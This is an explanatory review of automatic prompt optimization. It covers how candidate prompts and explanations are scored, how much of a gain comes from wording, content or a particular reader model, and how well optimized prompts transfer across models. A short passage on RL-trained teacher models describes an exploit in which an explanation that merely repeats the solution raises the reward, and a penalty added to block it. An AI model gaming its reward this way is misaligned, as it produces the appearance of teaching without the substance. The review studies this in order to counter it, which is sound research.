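# Scoring prompts and explanations across paraphrases and several reader models during optimization

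## How do optimizers score prompts and explanations, and what can paraphrases add?

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Results often depend on its wording, and testing different versions by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. This is called automatic prompt optimization. Most of these programs change only the prompt, not the model. They send the model text and read the text it returns, and they keep the prompt in ordinary, readable language.

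*A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as finding the prompt with the highest expected score on a task, out of all possible strings of text. Nobody can search that space completely, so practical optimizers approximate the answer with a loop, and most use some version of the same loop.

### The loop and the score

The optimizer starts from a seed prompt, often a plain sentence that a person wrote. A language model writes variants of it, called candidates. The optimizer then gives each candidate to a reader model, which may be the same model that wrote the variants, and runs it on every item in a set of task items with known answers. The candidate's score is based on how well the reader model does on those items. The optimizer keeps the best candidates, the writing model produces new variants of them, and the cycle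 repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, write the score in its usual form:

$$\hat S(p, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,y) \in D} s\big(M(q; p),\, y\big)$$

Here $p$ is the candidate, $D$ the set of items, $q$ a question and $y$ its correct answer. $M(q;p)$ is the reader model's answer to $q$ under prompt $p$, and $s$ measures how well that answer matches $y$. If $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is accuracy.

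Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop wants a model to sort customer messages into "refund", "repair" or "other". Its staff send faulty items under warranty to repair, even when the customer demands money back, but the seed prompt omits this rule: "Sort the message into refund, repair or other." The reader model labels five of ten test messages correctly, so the seed scores 0.5. The writing model uses the five mistakes to generate three candidate prompts. Candidate A adds the warranty rule and scores 0.8. Candidate B only rephrases the seed ("Decide which label suits the message") and scores 0.6. Candidate C adds "End your reply with the label alone" and scores 0.7. The optimizer keeps A and starts the next round from it.

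Real runs are not much bigger than this. Liu and colleagues score on 50 items, try four candidates per update, and run at most ten steps. They accept the best candidate if it gets at least one more item right than the current prompt.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate method to propose prompts. A model revises the prompt after reading a record of the reader's attempts, along with any error messages or comments from the scoring program. The optimizer tests the revised prompt on the same small batch of items as its parent, the prompt it was revised from, and moves it to a larger validation set only if it does better. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), the search picks parents with probability proportional to the number of validation items on which each ties for the best score, so a prompt that excels on only a few unusual items can still be chosen. At the end, the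 optimizer returns the candidate with the highest average score.

One of GEPA's seed prompts was a single line asking for a search query, given a question and a summary of documents already found. The optimized version fills most of a page. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the entities involved and tells the reader model to look for the connected one. The gain from that much added task knowledge probably doesn't depend on phrasing alone. But the optimizer tested this prompt in only one wording with one reader model, so the score doesn't separate the effect of the phrasing from that of the added knowledge.

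### Explanations as optimized text

The same loop works on explanations. The text is now an account of how to solve a problem or why a model behaved as it did, and its score depends on whether a reader does better with it than without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this by running one predictor model twice on the same case. In the first run, the predictor sees a question, another model's answer to it, and a changed question, and has to guess how that other model will answer the changed question. In the second run, it also sees the explanation. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps that predictor, which the literature calls simulatability.

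Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a teacher model to write explanations for a student model. The teacher receives a math or coding problem with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. The student then reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability that the student assigns to the correct solution. An explanation that merely repeats the solution would raise that probability without teaching anything, so Cetin and colleagues added a penalty for steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the question and the preceding steps. This penalty addresses one known exploit, but, as with prompts, the optimizer still rewards anything that raises the reader's score, whatever the reason.

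### Content, wording and reader

A candidate's gain over the seed can have three parts. The *content effect* is the part shared by all wordings with the same meaning, for readers in general. The *wording effect* is the part that depends on the exact wording. The *reader-specific effect* is the part that appears with only one reader model.

The shop's three candidates make the difference concrete. Suppose that its staff also test a few rewrites of each one, a rewrite being a paraphrase meant to keep the meaning and change only the wording, and that they repeat the test with another reader. (All numbers are invented.)

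| Prompt | Reader X, original wording | Reader X, average of rewrites | Reader Y, average of rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A: adds the warranty rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: rephrases the seed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: asks for the label at the end | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A's gain is a content effect, because the rule helps in any wording and with any reader. B's gain is a wording effect and vanishes when someone rewords the prompt. C's gain is specific to Reader X, which tends to put its label in the middle of a paragraph, where the scoring program misses it. Reader Y puts the label last without being asked. In practice, one candidate's gain usually mixes all three effects, and a phrase that helps by chance may help with only one reader.

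*Quirk exploitation* means selecting a text for wording effects or reader-specific effects instead of for what it says. If the writing model had found only half of the warranty rule, and that candidate had scored 0.6 with every reader and in every wording, an optimizer working with Reader X would have discarded it and kept C.

Holding back some items for a final test guards against a prompt that fits the training questions too closely, but it does not catch a wording effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, often saw training accuracy 5 to 20 percentage points above test accuracy, which is the kind of overfitting that held-out items reveal. But the final test uses the same wording and the same reader as the search, so a wording effect carries over intact to the new items.

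Yang and colleagues also give the best-known example of how large such effects can be. On a test set of grade-school math problems, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with an instruction that combines the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". Their results also differed by reader model. A longer step-by-step instruction scored 13 points lower than "Let's think step by step" on PaLM 2-L, but about the same on text-bison. This comparison is not fully controlled, because the instruction came at the start of the answer for one model and before the question for the other.

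PaLM 2-L is an old model, and the version tested here had not been trained to follow instructions. Newer readers are less sensitive to wording on many tasks, but not on all. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for answers of an exact length and varied only the wording of the requirement. Across the eleven models in the main analysis, compliance was 49.5% for "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The word "avoid" is only part of the cause at most, since another sentence built on it lowered compliance by under three points, while a purely positive sentence that named the number late lowered it by 18 points in a panel of nine models. The wording that lowered compliance most also differed from model to model, so the results depend on both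 the wording and the reader.

A serious objection, from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*, is that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. A reworded prompt leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, and a rigid matching rule marks it wrong. Over twelve prompt templates on one science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy was 0.28 under the usual automatic scoring and 0.005 when a language model judged the answers. The objection applies less to Zhan and colleagues, whose scoring program only counts words. It also applies more to averages than to single answers. When Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample, the verdict was the same under all twelve templates for only 73% of questions.

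Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern when they paraphrased the questions themselves. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points, yet the answers to up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Such changes mostly cancel out in an average over many questions, but an optimizer that works with 50 items and accepts a candidate for one extra correct answer has too few items to rely on that.

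The evidence on explanations is thinner. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied short descriptions of features, the patterns of internal activity that researchers isolate inside a model. A reader model scores each description by using it to predict where the feature is active. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions and measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that rewording changes nothing. When the reader had to predict the strength of activity word by word, reliability was 0.86 for features of one model and 0.93 for another. When it had to judge whether marked words fitted the description, reliability was 0.24 and 0.27. An explanation can therefore appear robust to rewording under one scoring task and fragile under another. The choice of reader also matters. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from trained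 models helped weak readers predict behavior but misled strong ones.

### Paraphrase as search and paraphrase as scoring

Many optimizers already use paraphrases, but as a source of new candidates. Ramnath and colleagues list several such optimizers. ProTeGi paraphrases its promising prompts and evaluates the results as new candidates. GrIPS edits prompts by paraphrasing, adding, deleting or swapping phrases. COPLE finds the words that most affect the score and tries replacing them, on the argument that a few synonyms can improve it significantly.

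The clearest example of selecting prompts for wording rather than meaning is the optimizer in *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025). Its main novelty is a rule for choosing among eleven known prompt-writing techniques, but it first needs a set of opening prompts. GPT-4o mini writes 19 variations of the original task description, with instructions to keep the meaning. The optimizer scores all 20 versions on 50 items and keeps the top five. GPT-4o mini then paraphrases each of those once more, which makes ten. If the paraphrases are faithful, all 20 versions mean the same thing, and their scores can differ only because of wording and chance.

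The later search can also find a near-paraphrase that scores higher. One task is to find the funniest distortion of a film title or a musician's name. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reader, the original description, which used the phrase "humorous edit that 'ruins'" the name, scored 18.5% on held-out items. The best description from EvoPrompt, the underlying optimizer without the writing tricks, used "eccentric twist that 'spoils'" instead and scored 31%. The change is very nearly a synonym swap, but it raised the score by 12.5 points. The best description found with the writing tricks included instructions to reread the question and follow set steps, and it scored 70.5%.

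Hua's objection has some force here. The scoring program of Ashizawa and colleagues accepts only what follows the words "the answer is" and requires an exact match. On a task with yes-or-no answers, the original prompt scored about 2%, far below what guessing would give, so the program must have been discarding most of the answers. Part of the winning prompts' gain probably came from the reader using the expected phrase more often. This hardly matters for selection, because a prompt that wins when its phrasing happens to bring out a certain answer format has won on a quirk of that phrasing.

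An optimizer's score gains are real if the exact prompt will always run on the model it was scored on. They become doubtful when the provider replaces the model, a colleague edits the prompt, or somebody reads the winning prompt to learn what helped.

The opposite use of paraphrase is to score a single candidate by how all its rewrites do. With $p_0$ as the candidate itself and $p_1$ to $p_K$ as its rewrites, the simplest such score is

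$$R(p) = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat S(p_k, D)$$

The nineteen paraphrases would then be further tests of one idea, rather than extra chances to find a lucky phrase, as they were in the search above. A gain specific to one phrasing would count for only a twentieth of the total. An optimizer can instead use the worst rewrite's score rather than the average. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) combines accuracy with the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a rewrite replaces the prompt. An optimizer can also average scores over several reader models, which is meant to reduce reader-specific effects.

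All of this depends on the rewriter, the model that produces the rewrites, because if a rewrite drops a condition, the candidate is scored lower for omitting something it did say. Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases of questions carefully. They discarded those that shared too many words with the original, had a language model check that each one asked for the same information, and used a separate program to confirm that the original and paraphrase each implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

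We still need to know how much quirk exploitation this kind of scoring removes, how much computation it adds, and how much accuracy it loses. The added computation is easy to estimate. A run by Ashizawa and colleagues tests 500 new prompts on 50 items each, which takes 25,000 calls to the reader. Adding five rewrites per prompt would raise that to 150,000, and using three readers would raise it to 450,000, not counting calls to the rewriter. Accuracy can suffer because an optimizer that discounts lucky phrasing will sometimes pass over the text that scores highest on the model its user plans to run.

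## How much of an optimized prompt's gain carries over to other models?

Scoring a candidate over many rewrites or several readers is worth its cost only if wording effects and reader-specific effects are large. The reader-specific effect is the easier one to estimate. Researchers optimize a prompt with one reader model, give the winning prompt unchanged to other models, and look at how much of the gain is left. The share that is left is the prompt's *retention*:

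$$\text{retention} = \frac{\hat S_Y(p^*) - \hat S_Y(p_{\text{seed}})}{\hat S_X(p^*) - \hat S_X(p_{\text{seed}})}$$

X is the reader used during the search, Y is the new reader, and $p^*$ is the optimized prompt. A value of 100% means Y gains as many points as X did, 0% means Y gains nothing, and a negative value means Y does better with the seed prompt.

### One optimizer, five tasks

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracies needed for this calculation. Its optimizer, GRACE, revises a prompt using a few questions the reader got wrong and a few it got right. It keeps the revision only if the validation score rises, and it compresses the prompt after five failed revisions in a row. The researchers ran GRACE with DeepSeek-V3 as the reader on five tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test problems, and then tested the optimized prompts on Llama 3.3 70B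 and GPT-4.1. The table converts their accuracies into retention and gains in percentage points.

| Task | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 | Gain on Llama | Retention | Gain on GPT-4.1 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes | 31.5 | 3.0 | 10% | 9.0 | 29% |
| Classifying translation errors | 18.6 | 2.9 | 15% | 7.9 | 42% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Recommending movies | 18.6 | 23.6 | 127% | 17.1 | 92% |
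| Reasoning about beliefs | 5.3 | 6.8 | 127% | −4.5 | −85% |
| Average of the five | 16.7 | 7.2 | 43% | 5.9 | 35% |

In the shape task, the model reads a line of drawing commands and names the shape they draw. The optimized prompt explains how to count sides, how to check whether the outline closes, and how to tell a rectangle from a kite. It took DeepSeek-V3 from 65.5% to 97%, but Llama only from 72.5% to 75.5% and GPT-4.1 from 43% to 52%. (The paper's transfer table prints 62.5% as DeepSeek-V3's starting score. The 65.5% in its table of detailed results is the figure that fits the printed average.)

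These percentages are hard to compare because the three models started from very different scores. A model that starts at 43% can gain up to 57 points, while one that starts at 94% can gain only six. On the sarcasm task, GPT-4.1 started at 93.7%, and even a prompt that GRACE optimized for it added only two points, so the zero in the table means little. The shapes result is more informative because GPT-4.1 had plenty of room to improve, reaching 94.5% with its own optimized prompt but 52% with the borrowed one.

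Chance also affects these gains. Llama's three-point gain on the shape task amounts to six questions out of 200. The gain on DeepSeek-V3 is also slightly inflated, because Shi and colleagues tested the prompts that had done best in validation and reported the best test result. Some shrinkage on another model would therefore be normal even without any reader-specific effect, but much less than the drop from 31.5 points to three.

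### Chess, entailment and code

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested many more pairs of models, with mixed results. They ran up to six optimizers on each of eight readers, which had to solve 559 held-out chess puzzles. Every search started from the same one-sentence instruction. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven readers to the seven other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The pairs are not independent, since each prompt appears in seven of them.

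A large gain on the original reader did not reliably carry over to other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from optimization, 7.6 points with its best optimizer, but its prompt lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. Jev 1.13 gained only two points with its best optimizer, yet its prompt raised accuracy on all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimizer achieved on average when optimizing directly for that model.

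Unlike the other readers, Jev picks a move from the list of legal ones instead of writing one, so it never loses points for an illegal or badly formatted move. When Jev is the reader, a search can therefore raise the score only by improving the choice of move, not by fixing such errors. This difference may affect how much of the gain carries over to other models.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found even less transfer. They ran GEPA separately on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was to decide whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. When they gave each model the prompts optimized for the others, accuracy on 400 test questions fell by 1.4% on average, so retention was typically zero or below. One model's prompt could help a second model even when the second model's prompt didn't help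 the first. Most prompts optimized for another model had little effect, and about 90% of a model's answers were the same as under its original prompt.

Chlenski and colleagues also took ten prompts from a search on GPT-4.1 and measured how far switching to each one moved every model toward or away from an answer on each question. On average, the shifts in one model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in another's. The figure was no higher for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although these two agreed more closely than any other pair when given the same prompt. Two models can therefore give similar answers to one prompt and still respond differently when that prompt changes.

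For code, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured the loss in another way. They compared a borrowed prompt with the best prompt they could find for the new model itself:

$$\Delta = \hat S_Y(p^*_X) - \hat S_Y(p^*_Y)$$

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-5's best prompt scored 68.7% on Llama 3.1 70B, 10.8 points below Llama's own best. Llama's best prompt scored only 2.4 points below GPT-5's own best when run on GPT-5, but GPT-5 solves nearly all of these problems with either prompt. Users can see from this gap how much there is to gain from optimizing again. The gap can't replace retention, because it leaves out the seed prompt's score. Wang and colleagues also report 68.7% for Llama with the default prompt, which is the seed here, so GPT-5's optimized prompt may have added nothing.

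Their results on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software, do let us calculate retention. A prompt optimized for o4-mini raised its success rate by 3.6 points. The same prompt added 1.4 points on o3 and 1.0 on Llama 3.1 70B, so retention was 39% and 28%. These percentages are rough even with 500 tasks, because the three gains amount to only 18, seven and five extra successes. On a smaller travel-planning test, retention from GPT-4o to o3 was 99% in one setup and −40% in another, but the number of successful plans never changed by more than five.

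### Prompts that kept most of their gain

Some prompts transfer far better. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) evolved ten system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, to make creative writing more varied. The model uses one of the ten at random for each response. The optimizer searches for prompts that make the model respond differently from how it responds by default or with the prompts already chosen, and it rejects any that lower quality too far.

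Chen and colleagues ran the search on Qwen3-1.7B and then used the same ten prompts on two much larger models. A separate model scored the responses from 1 to 5. Qwen3-1.7B gained 2.29 points in diversity, meaning how much its responses differ from one another, and 2.55 in novelty, meaning how far they depart from what the model would normally write. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 2.62 and 2.97, or 114% and 116% of the original gains. Qwen3-32B gained 1.28 and 2.09, or 56% and 82%. Quality fell by about as much on Qwen3-30B-A3B as on Qwen3-1.7B, and by less on Qwen3-32B.

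Starting scores are a smaller problem here than with GRACE. All three models started between 1.3 and 1.5 on diversity, and every model starts at 1 on novelty because the judge compares responses with the model's own usual output. But all three belong to one model family, which may make transfer easier.

The ten prompts probably also contained little that was specific to the small model. Chen and colleagues had a language model write ten system prompts without optimizing them. Averaged over three readers and four datasets, these prompts achieved 68% of the optimized set's diversity gain and 88% of its novelty gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from using varied instructions, not from optimizing them, and there is little reason for that benefit to disappear with another reader.

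### What separates good transfer from poor

GRACE's movie prompt suggests that a gain can carry over when it comes from supplying missing information. The seed only asks for movies similar to those on a list, without saying what counts as similar. The optimized prompt mainly tells the reader to choose from the same period if most of the listed movies share one, and to prefer a famous or acclaimed movie to one with a loosely related theme. A reader can't work out from the question that the answer key follows these preferences. Like the shop's warranty rule, they are information that every reader benefits from being given.

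The shape task contains much less information of this kind, because the drawing commands largely determine the answer. Readers fail by miscounting or skipping a step, and different models may fail at different steps. The translation task doesn't fit this explanation well. Its prompt also sets conventions, such as which label to choose when an error fits two categories, yet its retention was only 15% and 42%.

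The form of the prompt may also affect how much of the gain carries over. In the chess study, the optimizer that worked best for Flash Lite produced prompts that were 78% worked examples by length. The one that worked best for Jev relied more on written chess advice. If the transferred prompts followed this pattern, the advice carried over better than the examples, but two prompts are weak evidence.

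Overly specific instructions also seem to transfer poorly to other models. Shi and colleagues ran the same transfer test on PromptAgent, an optimizer that lacks GRACE's compression step, which removes such instructions. By the same calculation, PromptAgent's average retention was 18% on Llama and 20% on GPT-4.1, compared with 43% and 35% for GRACE. The two optimizers differ in other ways, so compression may not be the reason for the difference.

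Model size may also affect how well a prompt carries over. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier findings that prompts from small models work on larger ones, while using prompts from large models on smaller ones does harm. The creative prompts fit this pattern, but the chess results show it in only a few cases.

### Fitting the questions or fitting the reader

A prompt can also fail on a new reader model because it fits the questions used to optimize it too closely, a problem that does not depend on the reader. GRACE's translation prompt, for instance, mentions "Lower Austria" turning into "Upper Austria", which looks as if it came from a training question. Holding out a random share of the questions only partly guards against this, because near-copies of a question can end up in both sets.

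A topic-disjoint test changes the topics first and then the reader, so that the loss from each can be measured separately. The optimizer searches on one set of topics, and researchers then test the prompt on entirely different topics with the original reader. Any gain that disappears at this step was overfitting to the questions. They then test the prompt with a new reader on the same test topics, and any further loss is due to the change of reader.

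Wang and colleagues report results that come close to the first half of this test. They used GEPA to optimize prompts on a separate collection of coding exercises, and again on 50 questions from each benchmark. For o3, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 63.5% with the default prompt, 65.1% with prompts from the separate exercises and 66.2% with prompts from the benchmarks' own questions. For o4-mini, the figures were 65.1%, 69.5% and 69.2%. Prompts from the separate exercises therefore did almost as well as the benchmark prompts on o3 and slightly better on o4-mini, even though the benchmark prompts had been optimized on some of the test questions.

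The exception is Llama 3.1 70B. The GEPA prompt from the separate exercises cut its accuracy from 68.7% to 36.0% on HumanEval and from 65.6% to 25.9% on another set of simple programming problems. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to overfitting to the training exercises. They describe GEPA as adapting to the target model, so the losses don't appear to show that a prompt optimized for one model fails on another.

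The chess study shows a milder version of the same problem. Flash Lite's best prompt raised its puzzle score by more than seven points, but made no statistically significant difference to the average quality of its moves when it played a chess engine from standard openings. Flash Lite was the reader in both tests, so the change of task must explain why the improvement didn't carry over.

### A real weakness or a quirk

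If a prompt helps only one model even after a test has ruled out overfitting to the questions, it may be correcting a weakness that only that model has, rather than exploiting a quirk. For example, the shop's candidate C has zero retention because only Reader X needed to be told where to put the label. The instruction still helps Reader X because of its meaning, so a shop that uses only Reader X should keep it.

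Real models seem to benefit from different kinds of prompting. On the shape task, Shi and colleagues tried standard prompt additions that no optimizer had tuned to either model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 65.5% to 80% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 43% to 40%. Adding a few solved examples instead lowered DeepSeek-V3's score to 62% and raised GPT-4.1's to 70%. GRACE built its prompt from DeepSeek-V3's mistakes, so unsurprisingly that prompt did little for GPT-4.1.

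High retention doesn't prove that a prompt's gain comes from its content either. Models trained on similar text can respond to the same lucky phrase, and some unintelligible prompts work on several models.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart afterward. They had GPT-5 adapt o4-mini's optimized prompt for o3, guided by a summary of how the best prompts for the two models differed on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved 33.4% of the tasks with o4-mini's prompt and 46% with the adapted one. They instructed GPT-5 to preserve the original meaning, and if it did, this is a very large wording effect. But they also instructed it to build in the differences from the summary, so it may well have added content. A prompt that the same method produced for o3 on shorter coding problems contains a long list of specific requirements, such as handling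 empty inputs and leaving the original data unchanged.

A cleaner check is to reword the optimized prompt without changing its meaning and retest it on the original reader. Candidate C would keep its gain with Reader X, while a prompt whose gain came from a lucky phrase would lose most of it.

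## Why should scoring over several rewrites favor content over wording?

Rewording a finished prompt shows how much of its gain depends on phrasing, but by then the optimizer has already discarded the other candidates. Scoring rewrites during the search gives the same information while those candidates are still available. A simple statistical model shows how the benefit depends on how much the candidates differ in content and in wording.

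### A model of the score

The model treats the score of candidate $i$, in wording $k$ and with reader $m$, as a sum:

$$S_{ikm} = \mu + c_i + w_{ik} + r_{im} + x_{ikm} + e_{ikm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of all candidates, $c_i$ is the content effect, $w_{ik}$ the wording effect and $r_{im}$ the reader-specific effect. The interaction $x_{ikm}$ covers phrases that happen to help with only one reader. The last term, $e_{ikm}$, is sampling noise from the choice of test questions and from randomness in the reader's answers.

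Suppose the optimizer averages each candidate's score over $K$ wordings and $M$ readers, using $N$ calls to the readers in all. If the effects are independent of one another, the variance of the candidates' average scores is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{KM} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the effect with the same letter, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise in a single answer.

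Averaging over more rewrites and readers shrinks every effect except the content effect. Extra rewrites shrink the wording effect and the interaction, but not the reader-specific effect, so an optimizer with one reader could test a hundred rewrites and still choose the shop's candidate C, which helps only Reader X. Extra readers shrink the reader-specific effect and the interaction, but a phrase that most models respond well to keeps its advantage. Extra questions shrink only the noise.

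Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a longer formula of this kind for benchmark scores and applies it to a selection problem much like an optimizer's. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing calculated how many rating points a developer could expect to gain from luck alone by entering 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best result. With a single language model as judge and a single prompt, the expected gain was 56 points. Averaging over five wordings of the judge's prompt lowered it to 46, as did averaging over three judges. Doing both lowered it to 32. Much of the remaining gain came from the limited number of matches. With as many votes as a model typically has at launch, Messing projects a gain of 7 points when scores are averaged over both prompts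 and judges, compared with 41 for a single judge and prompt.

### Twenty candidates, one wording or four

This calculation uses illustrative numbers, not results from a study. An optimizer has 20 candidates, one reader and enough questions to make noise negligible. Content and wording effects are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 percentage points respectively. A candidate's gain is its lead over the average candidate.

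If the optimizer tests each candidate in one wording, the variance of the scores is $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$, where the first term comes from content and the second from wording, and their standard deviation is 3.61. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average, so the winner's expected gain is $1.87 \times 3.61 = 6.7$ points. Content accounts for 4/13 of the variance. With normal distributions, it accounts for the same fraction of the winner's gain, or 2.1 points, and the rest comes from wording that happened to score well.

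If the optimizer instead averages four wordings, including the original, the variance falls to $4 + 9/4 = 6.25$ and the standard deviation to 2.5. The winner's expected gain is now $1.87 \times 2.5 = 4.7$ points. Content accounts for 4/6.25 of that, or 3.0 points. The winner's original wording also gains 4.7 points on average, because all four wordings count equally in the selection. The table gives the results for other numbers of wordings.

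| Wordings per candidate | Expected gain in the original wording | Part due to content | Retention after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 31% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 47% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 64% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 3.7 | 3.7 | 100% |

Scoring over four wordings instead of one lowers the measured score by two points but raises the gain that remains after rewording by almost one point. Someone who looked only at the measured score would think the optimizer had become worse.

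Testing 20 candidates in four wordings each gives a larger expected gain from content than using the same 80 tests on 80 candidates in one wording each. With 80 candidates, the total expected gain is nearly nine points, but only 2.7 of those points come from content.

The normal distribution is one of the calculation's safer assumptions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply the same arithmetic to noise from small test sets. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, picked each round's winner on a small sample of questions, and checked what fraction of its lead remained on other questions. Their normal model predicted that fraction with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the fraction when a few rewrites were extremely bad, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034.

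A candidate can score above the average candidate and still be worse than the current prompt. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence seed often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. If the average candidate is five points worse than the current prompt, a candidate that beats the average by 4.7 points is still 0.3 points worse than the current prompt.

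The rewrites also have to be faithful and reasonably different from one another. If they reuse the same phrases, their wording effects will be similar and averaging will remove less of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the wording effects, four wordings yield 2.4 points of content instead of 3.0.

The calculation covers one round of selection, but most optimizers run many. The winner of one round becomes the prompt that later candidates must beat. If lucky wording gives it more than four extra points, a candidate with better content and ordinary wording will probably lose. Hu and Tang describe the same problem, which they call lock-in, for prompts whose scores were raised by a lucky draw of test questions. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

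They also found that better single decisions don't guarantee a better run. One of their stricter rules accepted a winner only if it won again on a second set of questions. Another discounted measured gains using results from a pilot. With 16 questions for selection, runs under these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below runs that accepted any improvement, though chance could explain both differences. The rules mainly made the optimizer accept fewer candidates, while averaging over wordings changes which candidate comes first, so this is only indirect evidence about rewrites. Still, it means the extra point of content in the example may not add up over successive rounds.

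### More rewrites for the same number of calls

An optimizer can score several rewrites without adding reader calls by splitting the questions randomly among them, instead of asking every question with every rewrite. With 48 questions and four wordings, the reader answers 12 questions per wording. It still answers 48 different questions once each, so the sampling noise is the same as with one wording, but the wording effect is averaged over four. In the formula, $K$ rises from 1 to 4 and $N$ stays at 48. The only extra calls are to the rewriter.

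Testing all four wordings on the same 12 questions would also take 48 calls, but it would be a worse use of them because the score would depend on 12 questions instead of 48, and an unusual question would count four times as much.

Every candidate should answer the same questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* that a score from ten questions of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, has a standard error of about 15 points. Much of that noise comes from question difficulty, which usually affects two prompts in the same direction, so it partly cancels when both answer the same questions. In their optimizer, keeping one set of questions for the whole run improved scores by 1.4 points. Dividing the questions among rewrites preserves this benefit, because each candidate still answers the whole set. An optimizer can also divide questions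 among readers, as long as each reader gets the same share for every candidate. Otherwise a candidate could win because a stronger reader answered the harder questions.

Noise still limits what rewrites can achieve. Hu and Tang's figures for how much two candidates' answers differ imply noise of roughly two to five points per candidate on 50 questions. Adding three points of noise to the example reduces the winner's expected content to 1.6 points with one wording. Dividing the same 50 questions among four wordings raises it to 1.9. Testing one wording on 200 questions also gives 1.9, and dividing the 200 questions among four wordings gives 2.6.

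*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which the model Gemma3 rated 2,780 research articles from their titles and abstracts. Each article received ten ratings, either from one prompt run ten times or from ten runs spread over three or four equivalent wordings. In 15 of 16 groups of wordings, the ratings from several wordings agreed better with an expert's ratings than those from a single wording did on average. In most groups, they agreed with the expert at least as well as the ratings from the best single wording.

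For five other models, averaging the ratings from all 58 prompts in the study gave a higher correlation with the expert than any individual prompt did. With Qwen3, for instance, the correlation was 0.43 for the average and 0.33 for the best prompt. This second result is weaker evidence about wording because it compares 58 ratings per article with one, and any averaging would have reduced noise and turned whole-number ratings into finer ones. Both results concern averaging a model's answers, not choosing among prompts, but they suggest that the errors of different wordings partly cancel.

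Dividing the questions among the rewrites leaves only twelve answers for each, too few for the optimizer to reliably find a candidate's worst rewrite. The optimizer also can't count how many answers change between rewrites, because each question is asked with only one of them. Optimizers that use such measures have to make the extra calls.

### How large are wording effects?

The benefit of rewrites depends heavily on the size of the wording effect, which the example assumed to be 3 points. If it were 1 point, again ignoring noise, choosing on one wording would give 3.3 points of content, and averaging four wordings would raise that only to 3.6.

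Published measurements seem to disagree widely. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions of eight benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning, from typos and stray punctuation to full paraphrases. They recorded whether each model answered each version correctly, and split the variance of the results in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

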